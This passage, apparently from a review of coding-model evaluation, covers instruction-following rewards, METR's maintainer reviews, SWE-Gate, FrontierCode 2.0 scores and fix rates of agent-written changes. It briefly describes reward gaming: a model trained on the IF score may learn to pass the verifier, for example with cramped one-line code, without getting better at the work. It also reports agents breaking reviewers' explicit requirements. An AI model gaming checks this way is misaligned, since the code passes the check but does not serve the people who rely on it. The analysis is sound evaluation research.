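Zhong and colleagues also recommend IF for training, where α becomes a trade-off between single answers, which their correlations don't measure. The best weights on Big-SWE-IF, 0.4 by Pearson's coefficient and 0.7 by Spearman's, would give these rewards to two flawed answers to a problem with one instruction:

| Answer | Reward at α = 0.4 | Reward at α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
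| Passes its tests but disobeys | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Obeys but fails its tests | 0.4 | 0.7 |

At α = 0.7, training would push a model towards the broken answer whenever it had to choose. Two ways of measuring agreement with the same ratings would therefore train opposite behavior, and neither uses evidence about which answer people prefer. A gate that gives credit for following instructions only when the code works would avoid the problem.

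Training models on IF because it correlates with votes can also weaken that correlation. If the correlation exists because IF reflects general ability, a model can raise its IF by practicing the 30 instructions without getting better at anything else. For example, it might learn to squeeze decisions into one-line expressions to stay under a branch limit. That code would pass the verifier but may annoy people who read it. After training, developers would need new votes to know whether IF still predicts preference.

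An experiment could show whether rewarding a model for following instructions leads it to write code people prefer. A developer would train two copies of a model on the same problems, rewarding one for passing tests and the other for both passing tests and following instructions. People would then submit their own requests and vote between the two copies' answers without knowing which was which. Because the copies would differ only in their reward, a clear win for the second would show that the added reward caused the preference. A correlation across existing models can't show this because those models differ in many other ways.

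### From short functions to whole projects

In large projects, maintainers often judge each change and decide whether to merge it into the official code. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who had written each one. The changes came from five models' attempts at problems in SWE-bench Verified, and nearly all had passed the tests.

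Maintainers don't always agree with each other either. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. Even after METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests might have caught.

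The models also ranked differently under maintainer review than under the tests. On the tests, GPT-5 could complete tasks that take a person 39 minutes about half the time, second only to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50 minutes. GPT-5's estimate fell to 2 minutes when maintainers judged the work, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the bottom, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 still led with 8. METR warns that these estimates are unstable. It also found GPT-5 much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, which fits GPT-5's low style score on SWE-IF. The reviews give Zhong and colleagues' view some support beyond a correlation across models, because maintainers judged each change.

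METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't produce acceptable changes, because the agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The newest model it tested was also from 2025. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) reports that AI fixes to his project went from plainly wrong to roughly right over the following year. That is one maintainer's experience, but it suggests that the rejection rate may have fallen.

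Models still break explicit instructions when they work on whole projects. In *SWE-Gate*, Li (2026) built 303 repair tasks around comments that reviewers had made on real changes to 75 Python projects. Four models received the reviewers' requirements with each task. Of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 (34%) broke those requirements. This measure is closer to what people want than IF is, because the requirements came from people reviewing that kind of code.

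But much of what maintainers want isn't in the request. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether models can infer it. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their projects, along with criteria for an acceptable change. The criteria include reusing the project's existing code, following its conventions and writing tests that would catch real bugs. If a request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the agent should fix both. As in earlier versions, a change that fails a blocking criterion scores zero.

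A model could do well on SWE-IF, where every instruction is in the prompt, and still do badly here. Cognition says that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications, and its own results leave plenty of room for improvement on informal ones. In October 2026, the best of the eight models it compared across versions scored 45.5%:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | Drop in points | FrontierCode 2.0 |
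|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |

The reference solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files on average than those in 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. Both versions come from the same maker and use much the same method, but the Spearman correlation between their results across these models is 0.83, and SWE-2 drops from third place to sixth. If the ranking can shift that much between two sets of whole-project tasks, a ranking based on single functions is an unreliable guide to the ranking on either set.

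Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 further reinforcement learning (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026), and the gain from that training carried over to larger tasks despite the drop. SWE-2 leads Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0. Finding out whether programmers prefer its code would take votes or reviews.

FrontierCode also predicts maintainers' decisions without recording them. Maintainers wrote the criteria in advance, and in 80% of the tasks the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Its standards may therefore be stricter than those of everyday reviews. To test how well it measures preference, researchers could have maintainers review new changes without seeing the scores, then compare their decisions with the scores.

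Even a real merge doesn't guarantee that people will stay happy with the code. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of human changes needed fixing, about 15% of the agents' would. A reviewer can miss such faults when merging, and an arena visitor choosing between two answers is even less likely to find them.
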